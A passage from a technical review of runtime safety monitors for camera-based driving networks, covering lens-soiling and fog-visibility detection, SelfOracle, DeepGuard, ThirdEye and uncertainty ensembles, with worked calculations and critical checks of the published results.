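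The results for whole images conflict: the network classified 99.8% of images correctly in one table, but in another its recall was only 52% to 58% and its false alarm rate was 14% to 16%. The first table covers 64,042 images, although the test set had only 15,291. If the stated split between training, validation and test images applies, more than half of the images in that table were training images, so the 99.8% is weak evidence of how the network would do on new images.

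One result in the same table avoids this problem. Uřičář and colleagues trained a copy of the network on only the front and rear cameras, then applied it to all four. It labelled 30% of the clean images as dirty. On the front and rear cameras, only 17 of 14,617 clean images had caused a false alarm, so nearly all the false alarms must have come from the side cameras. That implies a false alarm rate of about 60% on cameras that were not in the training data. A soiling detector may therefore need new training data whenever a manufacturer moves a camera.

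In *TiledSoilingNet*, Das, Křížek and colleagues (2020) changed the output to the share of each tile that each type of dirt covers, because one tile often contains several types. In *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025) trained segmentation networks to label every pixel. The best one labelled 94.0% of pixels correctly, compared with 87.4% for TiledSoilingNet. The comparison is only approximate, because TiledSoilingNet used Valeo's full collection and the segmentation networks used only the 5,000 images that Valeo released in its public WoodScape dataset.

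Beránek and colleagues also found serious faults in those 5,000 images. Most of the images come in runs of seven or eight consecutive frames, and the official split puts frames from the same run into both the training set and the test set, so a network can score well by memorizing the scene. Their new split keeps each run together. They also found 685 images with plainly wrong labels, 519 with ambiguous ones and about 1,375 with inconsistent ones. They cleaned only the training labels, so the 94.0% partly measures agreement with flawed test labels. It is also an average over pixels, so it doesn't measure how often a car would miss a badly soiled lens.

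Simulated dirt avoids the labelling problem because the software determines where the dirt goes. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) adds dirt to existing driving images at three levels of severity, placing patches at random within each cell of a 10 × 10 grid. Researchers can then run a perception network on the same scene with and without the dirt to measure how much it affects the network's output, which a soiling label alone can't show.

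### Visibility distance

A visibility monitor gives its result in metres, which makes it easier to compare with a stopping distance. The work below uses the 5% contrast limit, so for a fog density β the visibility V is

V = −ln(0.05) / β ≈ 3 / β

*Estimation of the Visibility Distance by Stereovision* (Hautière, Labayrade and Aubert, 2005) describes a method that measures contrast directly. Two cameras side by side record the same scene, and the shift of a point between the two images gives its distance. The software starts at the horizon and scans down the road surface. Around each point with a known distance, it finds the brightness threshold that best separates light pixels from dark ones and computes the contrast between them. It stops at the first point where the contrast exceeds 5% and takes that point's distance as the visibility distance.

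The method estimated visibility at about 260 metres in sunshine, which was the limit of the cameras, and about 75 metres in fog. Hautière and colleagues tested it on sequences of 1,000 images and found the fog readings quite stable, but they had no independent measurement of the fog to check the readings' accuracy. The method also relies on visible features in the distance, so it would give a short visibility even in clear air on a stretch of plain asphalt with no distant markings.

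*Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images* (Ding, Mota and colleagues, 2025) estimates β by following fixed points as the car approaches them. In fog, a dark post looks pale from far away and darkens as the car gets closer, at a rate that depends on β. The method fits β and the brightness of the fog to many such points at once. On three synthetic datasets, with visibility between 30 and 80 metres, the typical errors in β were 9%, 11% and 21%. The best competing method had errors of 17% to 28%.

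With a 20% error in β, the estimate for a true visibility of 50 metres could be anywhere from about 42 to 62 metres, which matters if the limit is tight. In one simulated town with 30 metres of visibility, the tracking software lost its position and produced no estimate. The averages leave this case out. A monitor that uses the method should therefore treat a missing estimate as an alarm.

Ding and colleagues also recorded over 40 minutes of driving in real fog. Like Hautière and colleagues twenty years earlier, they had no true values to compare their estimates with, so they could only check that the estimates matched how thick the fog looked. The method works only by day.

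Learned methods can estimate visibility from a single image. *DMRVisNet* (2021) builds the fog equation into a network and outputs a visibility value for each pixel instead of one for the whole image, which helps when fog is patchy.

### From a measurement to an alarm

An estimated visibility of 75 metres can trigger an alarm only if someone has decided how much visibility the car needs. Ferreira and colleagues describe how engineers derive such limits from a safety goal. For a mobile robot that "must not collide with a human", they compare its braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle that its laser detects. They warn that deriving limits is much harder when the system relies on camera images, because pixel values don't directly show what an object is.

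For fog, the calculation could start from the 51-metre stopping distance that Vassilev and colleagues gave for a car at 30 mph on wet asphalt. A visibility limit of 51 metres would be too low, because only 5% of the contrast would remain at that distance. If tests showed that the detector needs 20%, exp(−51β) would have to be at least 0.2, so β could be at most about 0.032 per metre and visibility would have to be at least 95 metres. If the monitor may underestimate β by 20%, a reading of 119 metres could mean a true visibility of 95, so the alarm should sound at 119. The limit also depends on speed, so a car could slow down and continue instead of handing over to the driver.

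The manufacturer normally sets this limit when it specifies the operational design domain, and a regulator may ask for the evidence behind it. Official definitions of fog are little help in choosing the limit because they aren't based on what a particular network can detect. Meteorologists commonly use a visibility threshold of 1,000 metres, and a French road-weather standard uses 400 metres.

The response to a dirty lens can be more gradual. Uřičář and colleagues suggest washing the lens, lowering the confidence of the network's output, or ignoring only the soiled part of the image. They are cautious about the last option because a CNN can use information from the whole image to classify one part of it, and they knew of no study of how partial soiling affects classification of the clean parts.

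### Three hard cases

A small patch of glare can hide the only pedestrian in the scene. If an object one metre wide and 10 metres away is 100 pixels wide in the image, a pedestrian 40 metres away is about 43 pixels tall and 13 wide. A patch just large enough to hide that person covers about 0.05% of a 1280 × 800 image. Headlights and reflections cause patches of this size all the time, so an alarm based on the share of the image affected would have to ignore them. A detector that reports where the glare is works better, because the monitor can apply a stricter limit to the road ahead and the pavement beside it. Many of these stricter alarms would still be false, because the detector cannot determine whether anyone is behind the glare.

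Thin fog causes the opposite problem, because one alarm for the whole scene can be too cautious. The light fog in *FogDrive* has a visibility of about 165 metres. At that visibility, an object 20 metres away keeps 70% of its contrast, and one 100 metres away keeps 16%. A car looking for a parking space can carry on as normal, but a car on a motorway may not detect a stopped vehicle in time. The visibility that triggers an alarm should therefore depend on the car's speed.

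On a dark road, a simple brightness check would raise an alarm all night, even where headlights make the lane and the cars ahead easy to detect. A contrast measure would avoid these false alarms but could overestimate visibility, which is more dangerous. Lane markings reflect headlights strongly, so contrast might be good 80 metres ahead when a pedestrian in a dark coat is invisible beyond 40. *Nighttime Visibility Analysis and Estimation Method in the Presence of Dense Fog* explains that fog has different visual effects at night than by day, so it also needs different methods at night.

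### What these monitors cover and how well they predict errors

Condition detectors need no access to the driving network, so a supplier can use the same one in cars with different networks. Their alarms are also easy to explain. A driver who sees "The rear camera is dirty" can check the camera and clean it, whereas a high score from the inner layers of a network doesn't tell the driver what to check or fix.

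Sharing layers with the driving network saves computing power but can make the monitor less independent. Uřičář and colleagues also trained a version of SoilingNet that shares its early layers with the networks for object detection and segmentation. Its recall was 55%, compared with 56% for a separate network. But a fault in the shared layers could affect both the monitor and the detector, and changing the driving network might mean retraining the monitor.

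A more basic weakness is that such a monitor detects only the conditions its developer listed. Ferreira and colleagues describe failures that can happen in perfect visibility, such as a dog on the road when the network has no class for dogs, or an overturned truck. A glare, soiling or fog detector would raise no alarm in either case. Adding detectors for more conditions also adds false alarms. Five independent detectors, each with a 1% false alarm rate, would together raise a false alarm on almost 5% of harmless frames.

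Even for a listed condition, the measurement predicts the network's errors imperfectly. In *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling*, Chaar and Weidl (2026) added synthetic fog to real driving images and trained a separate copy of an object detector for each fog density. The table shows the share of objects within 100 metres that each of three copies found. The visibility figures follow from β.

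| Visibility in the test images | Trained on clear images | Trained on light fog (100 m) | Trained on very heavy fog (25 m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added fog | 36.3% | 34.6% | 22.4% |
| 100 m | 27.6% | 33.7% | 25.6% |
| 50 m | 19.6% | 30.4% | 25.7% |
| 33 m | 12.3% | 26.5% | 24.3% |
| 25 m | 7.6% | 22.5% | 23.2% |

Visibility is a good guide to how well the copy trained on clear images performs, because the share of objects it found fell with each drop in visibility. But the copy trained on light fog found more objects at 25 metres of visibility than the clear-trained copy did at 50. A visibility limit that suits one network can therefore be far too strict or too lax for another, and a manufacturer that retrains its network should recalculate the limit. Williams proposes a more direct method but does not test it. A model would take measured conditions such as fog and light level and estimate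 the probability that the network will detect a given car.

Chaar and Weidl suggest using the fog level to choose between three networks, one trained on clear images, one on light fog and one on moderate fog. In their results, this would improve accuracy by less than two percentage points at any fog density compared with always using the network trained on light fog. Always using that network would also avoid the risk of choosing the wrong one because of an incorrect fog estimate.

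## SelfOracle: an autoencoder that flags unfamiliar driving images

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2020) presented SelfOracle, a monitor that learns what images from nominal driving look like and raises an alarm when the current images differ too much from them. A glare or fog detector covers only the conditions its developer listed, but SelfOracle needs no such list. Like those detectors, it uses only the camera image, so it is useful for networks that turn an image directly into a steering angle without giving a confidence score.

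### Reconstruction error

SelfOracle relies on an autoencoder, a DNN that compresses an image into a list of far fewer numbers than the image has pixels, then rebuilds the image from that list. The list is too short to hold a copy of the image, so the autoencoder has to use regularities in its training images, such as the usual shape of the road and the colour of the sky. Training needs no labels, because the original image is the correct answer. An autoencoder trained only on sunny roads should rebuild a sunny road well and a snowy one badly.

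The difference between the original image x and the rebuilt image x′ is the reconstruction error:

d(x, x′) = (1 / WHC) · Σ (x − x′)²

The sum runs over every pixel and colour channel, and W, H and C are the image's width, height and number of channels. If pixel values range from 0 to 1 and every rebuilt value is wrong by 0.1, the error is 0.01.

In one demonstration, Nvidia's DAVE-2 driving network drove four laps of a simulated track. SelfOracle's reconstruction error was low in sunshine and moderately higher in light rain, when the car no longer followed the centre of the road. The error crossed the alarm threshold in heavy rain at night, when the car drove off the road.

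Stocco and colleagues built five variants. Four rebuild a single image: an autoencoder with one hidden layer, one with five layers, a convolutional one, and a variational one. A variational autoencoder learns a probability distribution over the compressed lists, and its training keeps the lists of similar images close together. The fifth variant uses a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which retains information from earlier inputs, to predict the current frame from the frames before it. A high prediction error could be due to unfamiliar weather or a sudden movement.

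### From error to alarm threshold

The reconstruction error is above zero even in sunshine, so SelfOracle needs a threshold for acceptable error. The developer chooses a target false alarm rate ε for nominal driving, and the software calculates the threshold. Stocco and colleagues fitted a smooth curve, the Gamma distribution, to all the errors from nominal driving and calculated the threshold from the curve. A simpler method would be to sort the errors and pick the value that only a share ε of them exceeds, but very high errors are rare in nominal driving, so for a small ε the result would depend on a handful of frames.

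The Gamma distribution describes quantities that are always positive and occasionally large. For an error e, its density is

f(e) = β^α · e^(α−1) · exp(−βe) / Γ(α)

Here α is the shape, β is the rate, and Γ(α) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. The mean is α/β. SelfOracle uses this curve because the sum of the squared errors roughly follows a Gamma distribution if each pixel's error follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution around zero.

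The calculation is easiest when the shape is 1. The share of nominal frames with an error above a threshold θ is then exp(−θ/m), where m is the mean error. With a mean error of 0.01 and a target false alarm rate of 0.001,

θ = −0.01 × ln(0.001) ≈ 0.069

The threshold is about seven times the mean error.

Real errors were much less spread out. For the variational autoencoder on the DAVE-2 data, the fit gave a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, and therefore a mean of about 0.038. The threshold is then about 0.056 for a 5% target and 0.065 for a 1% target. Both are less than twice the mean, so a modest change in the images could push many harmless frames over the threshold.

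SelfOracle averages the error over the last k frames before comparing it with the threshold, so that a single odd frame does not cause an alarm. For example, if nine frames have an error of 0.04 and one has an error of 0.15, the average is 0.051. This is below both thresholds, although 0.15 is far above them. Averaging also delays real alarms slightly. Results changed little for k from 4 to 15.

### The simulated test

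Public driving datasets contain no crashes, so Stocco and colleagues tested SelfOracle in Udacity's driving simulator. They added a third track and wrote software that changes the light and weather during a drive. A full day-night cycle takes 60 seconds. Rain, snow and fog also rise and fall in intensity over 60 seconds, with rain ranging from 100 to 10,000 particles a second.

The researchers recorded 124,638 images while driving the tracks in sunshine at up to 30 mph. They used these images to train the autoencoders and three lane-keeping networks: DAVE-2, Epoch and Chauffeur. All three networks learn to steer by imitating a human driver. Chauffeur uses a sequence of 100 frames for each steering decision.

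Each network then drove two laps of each track in eight conditions, for a total of 72 simulations. One condition was the original sunshine, four had a single change (the day-night cycle, rain, snow or fog), and three combined the day-night cycle with one kind of weather.

Stocco and colleagues counted crashing or leaving the road as a failure. They did not count individual steering errors, because the best steering angle is often unknown and a later correction can make up for a small error. After each failure, the simulator put the car back on the road further along the track.

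They divided the recordings into windows of 30 frames, or about 3 seconds. A correct alarm had to fall in the window that ended 50 frames, or more than 4 seconds, before a failure, so an alarm only 2 seconds before a crash counted as a miss. This rule is demanding but sensible, because at 30 mph a car travels about 54 metres in 4 seconds, slightly more than the 51 metres that Vassilev and colleagues calculated it would need to stop on wet asphalt.

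The monitor ran on recorded images, so its alarms did not slow or stop the car. The test therefore measured prediction only.

### Results

With its threshold set for a target false alarm rate of 5%, the best variant predicted 77% of the failures and raised false alarms in 4.6% of nominal windows. With a 1% target, it predicted 55.9% of failures and raised false alarms in 0.2% of nominal windows. In the introduction to a preprint of the same paper, Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019) reported the 77% with a false alarm rate of 1% in nominal driving. The preprint's own results don't support that combination, and the published version leaves it out.

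The table shows the results for all variants and for the baseline, an input check from *DeepRoad*. "Altered conditions" means changed light or weather, and the false alarm rates are for the 5% target.

| Monitor | AUROC | Failures predicted, 5% target | False alarms, nominal | False alarms, altered conditions | Failures predicted, 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational | 0.924 | 77.0% | 4.6% | 11.9% | 55.9% |
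| One hidden layer | 0.907 | 72.4% | 5.2% | 10.6% | 59.7% |
| Five layers | 0.911 | 55.9% | 4.5% | 6.1% | 11.0% |
| Convolutional | 0.864 | 3.6% | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Sequence (LSTM) | 0.915 | 9.8% | 0% | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| DeepRoad's input check | 0.799 | 32.7% | 5.4% | 9.7% | 20.9% |

Choosing between the two thresholds is difficult. With one, false alarms occur in 4.6% of 3-second windows, or roughly once a minute, which few drivers would tolerate in good weather. The other reduces the rate to 0.2%, or roughly once every 25 minutes, but the monitor misses over 40% of failures.

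The sequence variant had almost as high an AUROC as the variational autoencoder, but it predicted fewer than 10% of failures because its threshold was too high. That threshold, set from a Gamma fit, should have produced false alarms in about 5% of nominal windows but produced none. Stocco and colleagues take the nominal false alarm rates as support for the Gamma distribution. This is reasonable for three of the autoencoders at the 5% target, but a developer would still need to check the threshold on separate recordings.

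SelfOracle's variational autoencoder predicted 76% of failures for the driving network DAVE-2, 76% for Epoch and 81% for Chauffeur. The results are not broken down by weather, so we can't tell whether it worked better in fog than at night.

The claim of "up to six seconds in advance" comes from a separate comparison, in which Stocco and colleagues moved the window further back from the failure. Performance fell only slightly, even at 60 frames. They advise caution here because the weather on these tracks changed smoothly and conditions were nearly always somewhat abnormal. An alarm six seconds before a crash may have been only a response to the rain in which the crash later happened. In a sudden fog bank or at a tunnel exit, the images might not look unfamiliar until a moment before the failure.

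### DeepRoad's input check

*DeepRoad* (2018) is mainly a method for testing driving networks before they are used. It generates snowy or rainy versions of a driving scene and looks for cases where the network steers differently although the road is the same. It also checks for unfamiliar images. A second network, trained on everyday photographs, converts each image into a long list of visual features, which a statistical method reduces to three numbers. The check then measures how far these numbers are from those of the most similar images in the driving network's training data.

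SelfOracle's variational autoencoder predicted more than twice as many failures as DeepRoad's check, with a slightly higher false alarm rate. It took about 3 milliseconds per image, compared with 45 for DeepRoad's. Both are fast enough for the 10 to 13 frames a second in this test, but DeepRoad's check would be too slow for a camera running at 30 frames a second, which leaves 33 milliseconds per frame. The comparison uses Stocco and colleagues' own version of DeepRoad's check, because the original code was not available. They gave it 3,000 training images instead of the original 600, so they probably did not put it at a disadvantage.

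### How much of the time the alarm was on

The false alarm rate of 11.9% in altered conditions leaves out many alarms. Stocco and colleagues assumed that a first false alarm would start a recovery procedure, so they did not count false alarms in the windows directly after it. The convolutional variant raised no alarms at the 1% target, and its results cover 16,242 harmless windows in altered conditions. The results for the variational autoencoder at the 5% target cover 8,649 (1,027 with a false alarm and 7,622 without), which is 7,593 fewer.

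If the missing 7,593 windows were all continuations of earlier false alarms, as the description implies, the alarm was on in about 53% of harmless windows. It was on in 77% of the windows before a failure. The monitor did distinguish the two, but random alarms at the same 53% rate would have caught about half the failures. By the same calculation, DeepRoad's check raised an alarm in 28% of harmless windows and 33% of those before a failure, barely better than chance.

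Ignoring repeated alarms makes sense if the driver takes over at the first one and keeps control until the weather improves. It makes less sense if the car is meant to keep driving itself through light rain, because the monitor would alert the driver during much of the journey. Even without the repeats, only 28% of the variational autoencoder's alarms in altered conditions were correct (405 correct, 1,027 false).

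### Why unfamiliar images are an imperfect warning

The autoencoder is trained on the same images as the driving network, but it has no information about what that network learned from them. Chauffeur had 121 counted failures, compared with 196 for DAVE-2, apparently because Chauffeur coped better with the changed conditions. SelfOracle still flagged those conditions as unfamiliar, so only 20% of its alarms for Chauffeur were correct, compared with 33% for DAVE-2. Improving a driving network can therefore make this kind of monitor less precise.

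Stocco and colleagues expected more false alarms in altered conditions than in nominal ones, because light rain or a slight loss of daylight often causes no failure, and they considered the increase moderate. Their false-alarm figure for nominal conditions is favourable because it comes from the same three tracks and the same sunshine as the training images. They did not test sunny roads with different trees, buildings or road markings, which could cause more false alarms.

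SelfOracle can also make the opposite error and miss a failure on a familiar image. For example, a driving network might learn to mistake a certain shadow for the edge of the road. If that shadow appeared in many sunny training images, the autoencoder would rebuild such an image well, and SelfOracle would raise no alarm as the car steered off the road. The test provides little evidence about this risk because Stocco and colleagues tuned all three networks until they could drive several sunny laps without failing, so the failures came almost entirely from changed light and weather.

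Averaging over the whole image also makes small objects hard to notice. If an unexpected pedestrian covers 0.5% of the image and the autoencoder gets each of those pixels wrong by 0.5, the average error rises by only 0.00125. In the DAVE-2 example, the gap between the mean error and the 5% threshold was about 0.018, or 14 times as much. The simulated tracks had no pedestrians or other cars, so the test did not cover such cases.

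Darkness and fog may also make the autoencoder's error small on unfamiliar images. If the autoencoder gets each pixel wrong by 20% of its brightness, a pixel with a brightness of 0.5 contributes a squared error of 0.01, while one with a brightness of 0.05 contributes 0.0001. A dark image can therefore have a small error even when the autoencoder rebuilds it badly in relative terms. Thick fog leaves little detail to get wrong. This would be a serious weakness in a monitor meant for poor visibility, and results for each type of weather would show whether it happened.

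In defence of the simulator, Stocco and colleagues cite Haq and colleagues (2020), who found that driving networks make similar prediction errors on simulated and real images. This is some evidence that the simulated cars failed realistically, but it does not establish that an autoencoder would separate real drizzle from real heavy rain. Stocco and colleagues also argue that their test is harder than earlier ones that treated motorway scenes as normal and city scenes as abnormal. This is a good point, since a monitor on the road has to detect when a familiar road becomes too dark or too wet.

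### Retraining the monitor

Two of the original researchers, Stocco and Tonella, later tried to reduce SelfOracle's false alarms. In *Towards Anomaly Detectors that Learn Continuously* (2020), they retrained the autoencoder with images from later drives. They extended the method in *Confidence-driven Weighted Retraining for Predicting Safety-Critical Failures in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), where they attribute SelfOracle's considerable number of false alarms mainly to an imbalance in the training images. An autoencoder rebuilds common scenes better than rare ones, so a safe but unusual stretch of road can have a high error.

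Their method compares each alarm with a measure of how well the driving network is doing, such as the car's distance from the centre of its lane or how much the steering angle varies when random parts of the network are switched off. If the monitor raises an alarm while the driving network is confident, the software treats the alarm as false and saves the image to retrain the autoencoder. The autoencoder isn't retrained on low-confidence images, so those should continue to cause alarms.

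Retraining needs no human labels, but in the first version every false alarm enlarged the training set, and the autoencoder could forget what it had learned. The 2021 version gives more weight to images with certain reconstruction errors instead of adding data. Stocco and Tonella report that retraining greatly reduced the false alarm rate and that the monitor could still predict failures several seconds ahead.

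The method depends on a reliable measure of confidence. If a driving network is confident but wrong in fog, the software could save the foggy images as harmless and train the monitor to ignore them. Distance from the lane centre is a safer measure because it reflects where the car is. A simulator provides that distance exactly, but a real car would usually have to estimate it, often from the same camera.

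The size of the compressed list also affects how well the monitor works. If the list is too long, the autoencoder may rebuild even unfamiliar images well, so the monitor misses failures. If it is too short, the autoencoder rebuilds ordinary images badly, which causes false alarms. Stocco and Tonella describe both risks, and developers have to balance them by testing different sizes.

### DeepGuard

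SelfOracle raises an alarm but leaves the response to another system. Hussain, Ali and Hong (2021), in *DeepGuard*, added the response. They used the same simulator and the same three driving networks, and they also set the threshold with a Gamma distribution. DeepGuard then reacts in three stages as the reconstruction error rises:

- From 0.05, it first waits to see whether the disturbance passes, and warns the driver if the error exceeds 0.055.
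- From 0.059, it also slows the car down.
- From 0.069, it can brake to a stop and hand control to the driver. (The match with the threshold in the earlier example is a coincidence.)

The best variant, again a variational autoencoder, predicted 93% of failures for Chauffeur, 83% for DAVE-2 and 80% for Epoch. Hussain and colleagues compare the 93% with SelfOracle's 77%, but the 93% is for Chauffeur alone, while the 77% is for all three driving networks together. Adding up their counts for the three networks gives 84% of failures predicted, with a false alarm rate of 12%. SelfOracle predicted 7 percentage points fewer failures at about the same false alarm rate.

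Even this difference may not be due to a better monitor. Hussain and colleagues retrained the driving networks and made new recordings for DeepGuard, but copied the SelfOracle and DeepRoad results from the 2020 paper, so the weather, failures and driving quality may have differed between the two tests. Stocco and colleagues meant SelfOracle's alarm to come before a failure, and the recovery period after a failure was part of how they divided up the recordings. Hussain and colleagues wrongly state that SelfOracle acts only after a failure has happened.

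DeepGuard's interventions prevented between 86% and 91% of the failures it predicted, depending on the variant and the driving network. For the variational autoencoder, multiplying this rate by the share of failures predicted gives an overall prevention rate of about 85% for Chauffeur, 74% for DAVE-2 and 71% for Epoch. These figures are harder to interpret than a count of crashes, because nobody can observe whether a car that slowed down or stopped would otherwise have crashed. An unnecessary stop might therefore count as a success. A fairer test would repeat each drive with and without the interventions and count crashes and unnecessary stops.

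Later monitors made more use of the driving network itself. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) reported better predictions from maps of the image areas that influence the network's steering.

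## Attention maps and model disagreement as warning signals

SelfOracle examines only the camera image, but a monitor with access to the driving network can also check which parts of the image influence the steering, or whether slightly altering the network or the image changes the steering.

### How ThirdEye scores attention maps

An attention map shows how strongly each pixel influences a network's output. ThirdEye, which Stocco and colleagues built in 2022, calculates it as a gradient:

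h(x) = ∂f(x)/∂x

Here f(x) is the steering angle for image x. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 changes the steering by 0.0002, that pixel gets a value of 0.02. Gradients can differ sharply between nearly identical images, so ThirdEye adds random noise to 20 copies of the image, computes a map for each and averages the maps. On a sunny road, the high values lie along the two edges of the lane. In an example from a few seconds before a failure, many of the high values had moved to the background.

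ThirdEye can turn the maps into a score in three ways:

- It averages the values of all pixels in the map.
- It averages the change in each pixel since the previous map, because attention that jumps around may mean that the network is unsure.
- It measures how badly an autoencoder trained on maps from sunny drives rebuilds the current map.

As published, the second formula averages signed differences, so increases and decreases cancel out. If attention moved from the lane to a hedge without changing in total, the score would be zero. The software probably uses absolute values, since the scores were all positive.

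ThirdEye then compares the highest score in each one-second window with a threshold. Like SelfOracle, it sets the threshold by fitting a Gamma distribution to scores from sunny drives. Using the highest score worked much better than using the average.

The earlier *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) trained a second network to predict the driving network's steering error. This second network predicted the error better from attention maps than from camera images. But training it requires the correct steering angle for every image, while ThirdEye needs only recordings of normal driving.

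### Bad weather and damaged networks

Stocco and colleagues tested ThirdEye in SelfOracle's simulator with the driving network DAVE-2. They used 21 drives in severe conditions, such as snow at night, and 30 in daytime rain, fog or snow. Another 20 drives were in sunshine, with networks deliberately damaged by software that imitates developers' mistakes, such as wrong labels in the training data or a badly chosen learning rate. The drives contained 349 failures, about two thirds of them from damaged networks.

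The table compares ThirdEye's second score with SelfOracle, with results averaged over alarms one, two and three seconds before a failure. Both monitors had a target false alarm rate of 5% in sunshine.

| Cause of failure | ThirdEye, recall | ThirdEye, precision | SelfOracle, recall | SelfOracle, precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe conditions | 100% | 30% | 87% | 23% |
| Milder weather | 96% | 34% | 98% | 23% |
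| Damaged network | 100% | 69% | 74% | 48% |

ThirdEye's advantage was largest with damaged networks. One such network missed a right-hand bend and drove the car straight off the road. ThirdEye's score rose above the threshold a few seconds before the car left the road, but SelfOracle's rose only once the car was on the grass, because the image had looked normal until then. In milder weather, SelfOracle caught slightly more failures than ThirdEye, but more of its alarms were false.

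### Disagreement between predictions

Another approach is to obtain several steering predictions for the same image and measure how much they differ. For N predictions y₁ to y_N, the mean and variance are

μ = (1/N) · Σ yₙ

σ² = (1/N) · Σ (yₙ − μ)²

The car can steer by the mean, and the monitor raises an alarm if the variance exceeds a threshold.

Monte Carlo dropout gets several predictions for each image from a single network. Dropout switches off random units during training so that the network does not rely too heavily on a few of them. Developers normally disable it after training, but this method keeps it on and runs the network repeatedly, with different units off each time. A deep ensemble instead uses several copies of the network, trained on the same images from different random starting values. The copies should agree on images like those in training, where they all learned the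 same answer, but may differ on others. Both methods mainly measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the network has learned.

Suppose five copies of a steering model predict 0.10, 0.11, 0.09, 0.10 and 0.10, where 1 means steering fully to the right. The mean is 0.10. The squared differences from it add up to 0.0002, so the variance is 0.00004. On a snowy road, the same copies might predict 0.30, −0.10, 0.05, 0.20 and −0.05. The mean is 0.08, which is almost the same steering command, but the variance is 0.0226, or 565 times as high. A threshold of 0.001 would separate the two cases.

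Now suppose the road bends left and the correct value is −0.20, but all five copies mistake a bank of snow for the edge of the lane. They again predict 0.10, 0.11, 0.09, 0.10 and 0.10. The variance is still 0.00004, so there is no alarm as the car steers the wrong way. The average squared error of the copies has two parts:

average of (yₙ − y)² = σ² + (μ − y)²

Here y is the correct value. The second part is 0.30², or 0.09, and the variance adds only 0.00004. The monitor measures the variance but cannot measure the second part without knowing y. Copies trained on the same images have the same gaps in their training data, so they could plausibly agree on a wrong value.

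### The 2024 comparison

Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, tested 63 versions of Monte Carlo dropout and 30 ensembles of 2 to 120 networks, with five alarm thresholds. They used the recordings from the ThirdEye study, which cover more than 70 simulated drives, and counted 265 failures in them.

They ranked the monitors by F3, a score that combines precision P and recall R:

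F3 = 10PR / (9P + R)

Written with counts of alarms, this becomes

F3 = 10TP / (10TP + 9FN + FP)

so one missed failure lowers the score as much as nine false alarms. This makes sense if a miss means a crash and a false alarm means a moment's annoyance, but it can make an unusable monitor look good. A monitor that catches every failure but raises four false alarms for each correct one scores 71%. One that raises no false alarms but misses 30% of failures scores 72%. If one window in five comes just before a failure, an alarm that never switches off also scores 71%.

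The table shows averages over the three groups of drives and the three warning times.

| Monitor | Recall | Precision | F3 | Recall 3 seconds ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 | 94% | 96% | 94% | 84% |
| Ensemble of 10 | 96% | 79% | 92% | 88% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 94% | 78% | 90% | 84% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 runs | 92% | 37% | 76% | 83% |
| SelfOracle | 79% | 60% | 75% | 64% |
| ThirdEye | 88% | 24% | 66% | 82% |

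Grewal and colleagues report that their methods detected 6 to 15% more failures than two older monitors, ThirdEye and SelfOracle. These figures appear to be percentage points of recall, since the large ensemble's recall of 94% is 6 points above ThirdEye's and 15 above SelfOracle's. Monte Carlo dropout and SelfOracle have almost the same F3 score, but 63% of Monte Carlo dropout's alarms were false, compared with 40% of SelfOracle's.

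Small ensembles also raised many false alarms in severe weather, which the averages don't show. The ensembles of 5 and 10 networks caught every failure in these conditions, but only 42% of their alarms were correct, or about 138 false alarms for every 100 failures caught. Their F3 was 87%, lower than SelfOracle's 92%. Only the ensemble of 50 had both perfect recall and perfect precision in severe weather. Small ensembles detected most failures without any false alarms only in some of the milder weather and damaged-network tests, despite the claim in the paper's summary that ensembles did so even with relatively few networks.

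A monitor with perfect measured precision might still raise false alarms in harmless rain. This study and the ThirdEye study each report both counting false alarms in sunny drives and measuring precision in abnormal conditions. If the false alarms came only from sunny drives, the precision figures don't measure how often light rain or dusk would trigger an alarm without a failure.

The comparison also favours the new methods in one respect. Grewal and colleagues chose the best versions and thresholds for these methods using the same failures on which they reported results. They chose the best thresholds for SelfOracle and ThirdEye in the same way, but tested only one version of each. Testing on new recordings would give a fairer estimate of the new methods' advantage.

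Small changes in the test greatly affected the older monitors' scores. In severe conditions, ThirdEye had an F3 of 80% and SelfOracle 33% in the 2022 study, compared with 66% and 92% in the 2024 study. The 33% seems to be a mistake, because SelfOracle's reported precision of 23% and recall of 87% give an F3 of about 68%. ThirdEye's claimed improvement of 142% over SelfOracle would then be about 18%. The 2024 study also adjusted the windows to each recording's frame rate and used a stricter threshold for SelfOracle, which may explain much of the remaining difference.

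### Warning time and computing cost

Every monitor in the table missed more failures as the required warning time grew. The ensemble of 50 caught all failures one second ahead and 84% three seconds ahead. A car at 30 mph travels about 40 metres in three seconds, which is less than its stopping distance on wet asphalt. The researchers consider three seconds enough to prevent failures in this simulator, but a real car in rain might still leave the road unless the driver could steer it back.

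In severe conditions, ensembles caught every failure even three seconds ahead. In milder weather, the detection rate of the ensemble of 50 dropped from 100% two seconds ahead to 70% three seconds ahead. As with SelfOracle, early alarms in severe weather may be triggered by the weather rather than the coming failure.

Computing time varied widely. On a desktop processor, the ensemble of 5 took 2.5 milliseconds per image, the ensemble of 50 took 17.7, SelfOracle took 12.8, and Monte Carlo dropout with 32 runs took 13.6. ThirdEye took about 105 times as long as an ensemble, or roughly 260 milliseconds per image if that means the ensemble of 5. That is too slow to keep up with a camera recording even 10 frames a second.

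Ensembles were fast because DAVE-2 is small. Each copy takes about 4.7 megabytes, so several fit in memory and can run at the same time. Monte Carlo dropout uses less memory but needs many runs and may require changes to the driving network. Networks with more than 40% of their units switched off could not complete a lap.

### MarMot: altering the image

Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023), in *MARMOT*, check the driving network by altering the image instead of the network. The idea comes from metamorphic testing, which looks for violations of a known relation between outputs when the correct output itself is unknown. For example, if a centred camera image is mirrored left to right, the steering should have the same size and the opposite sign. The score is the difference between the expected and the actual result:

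u = | −s − s′ |

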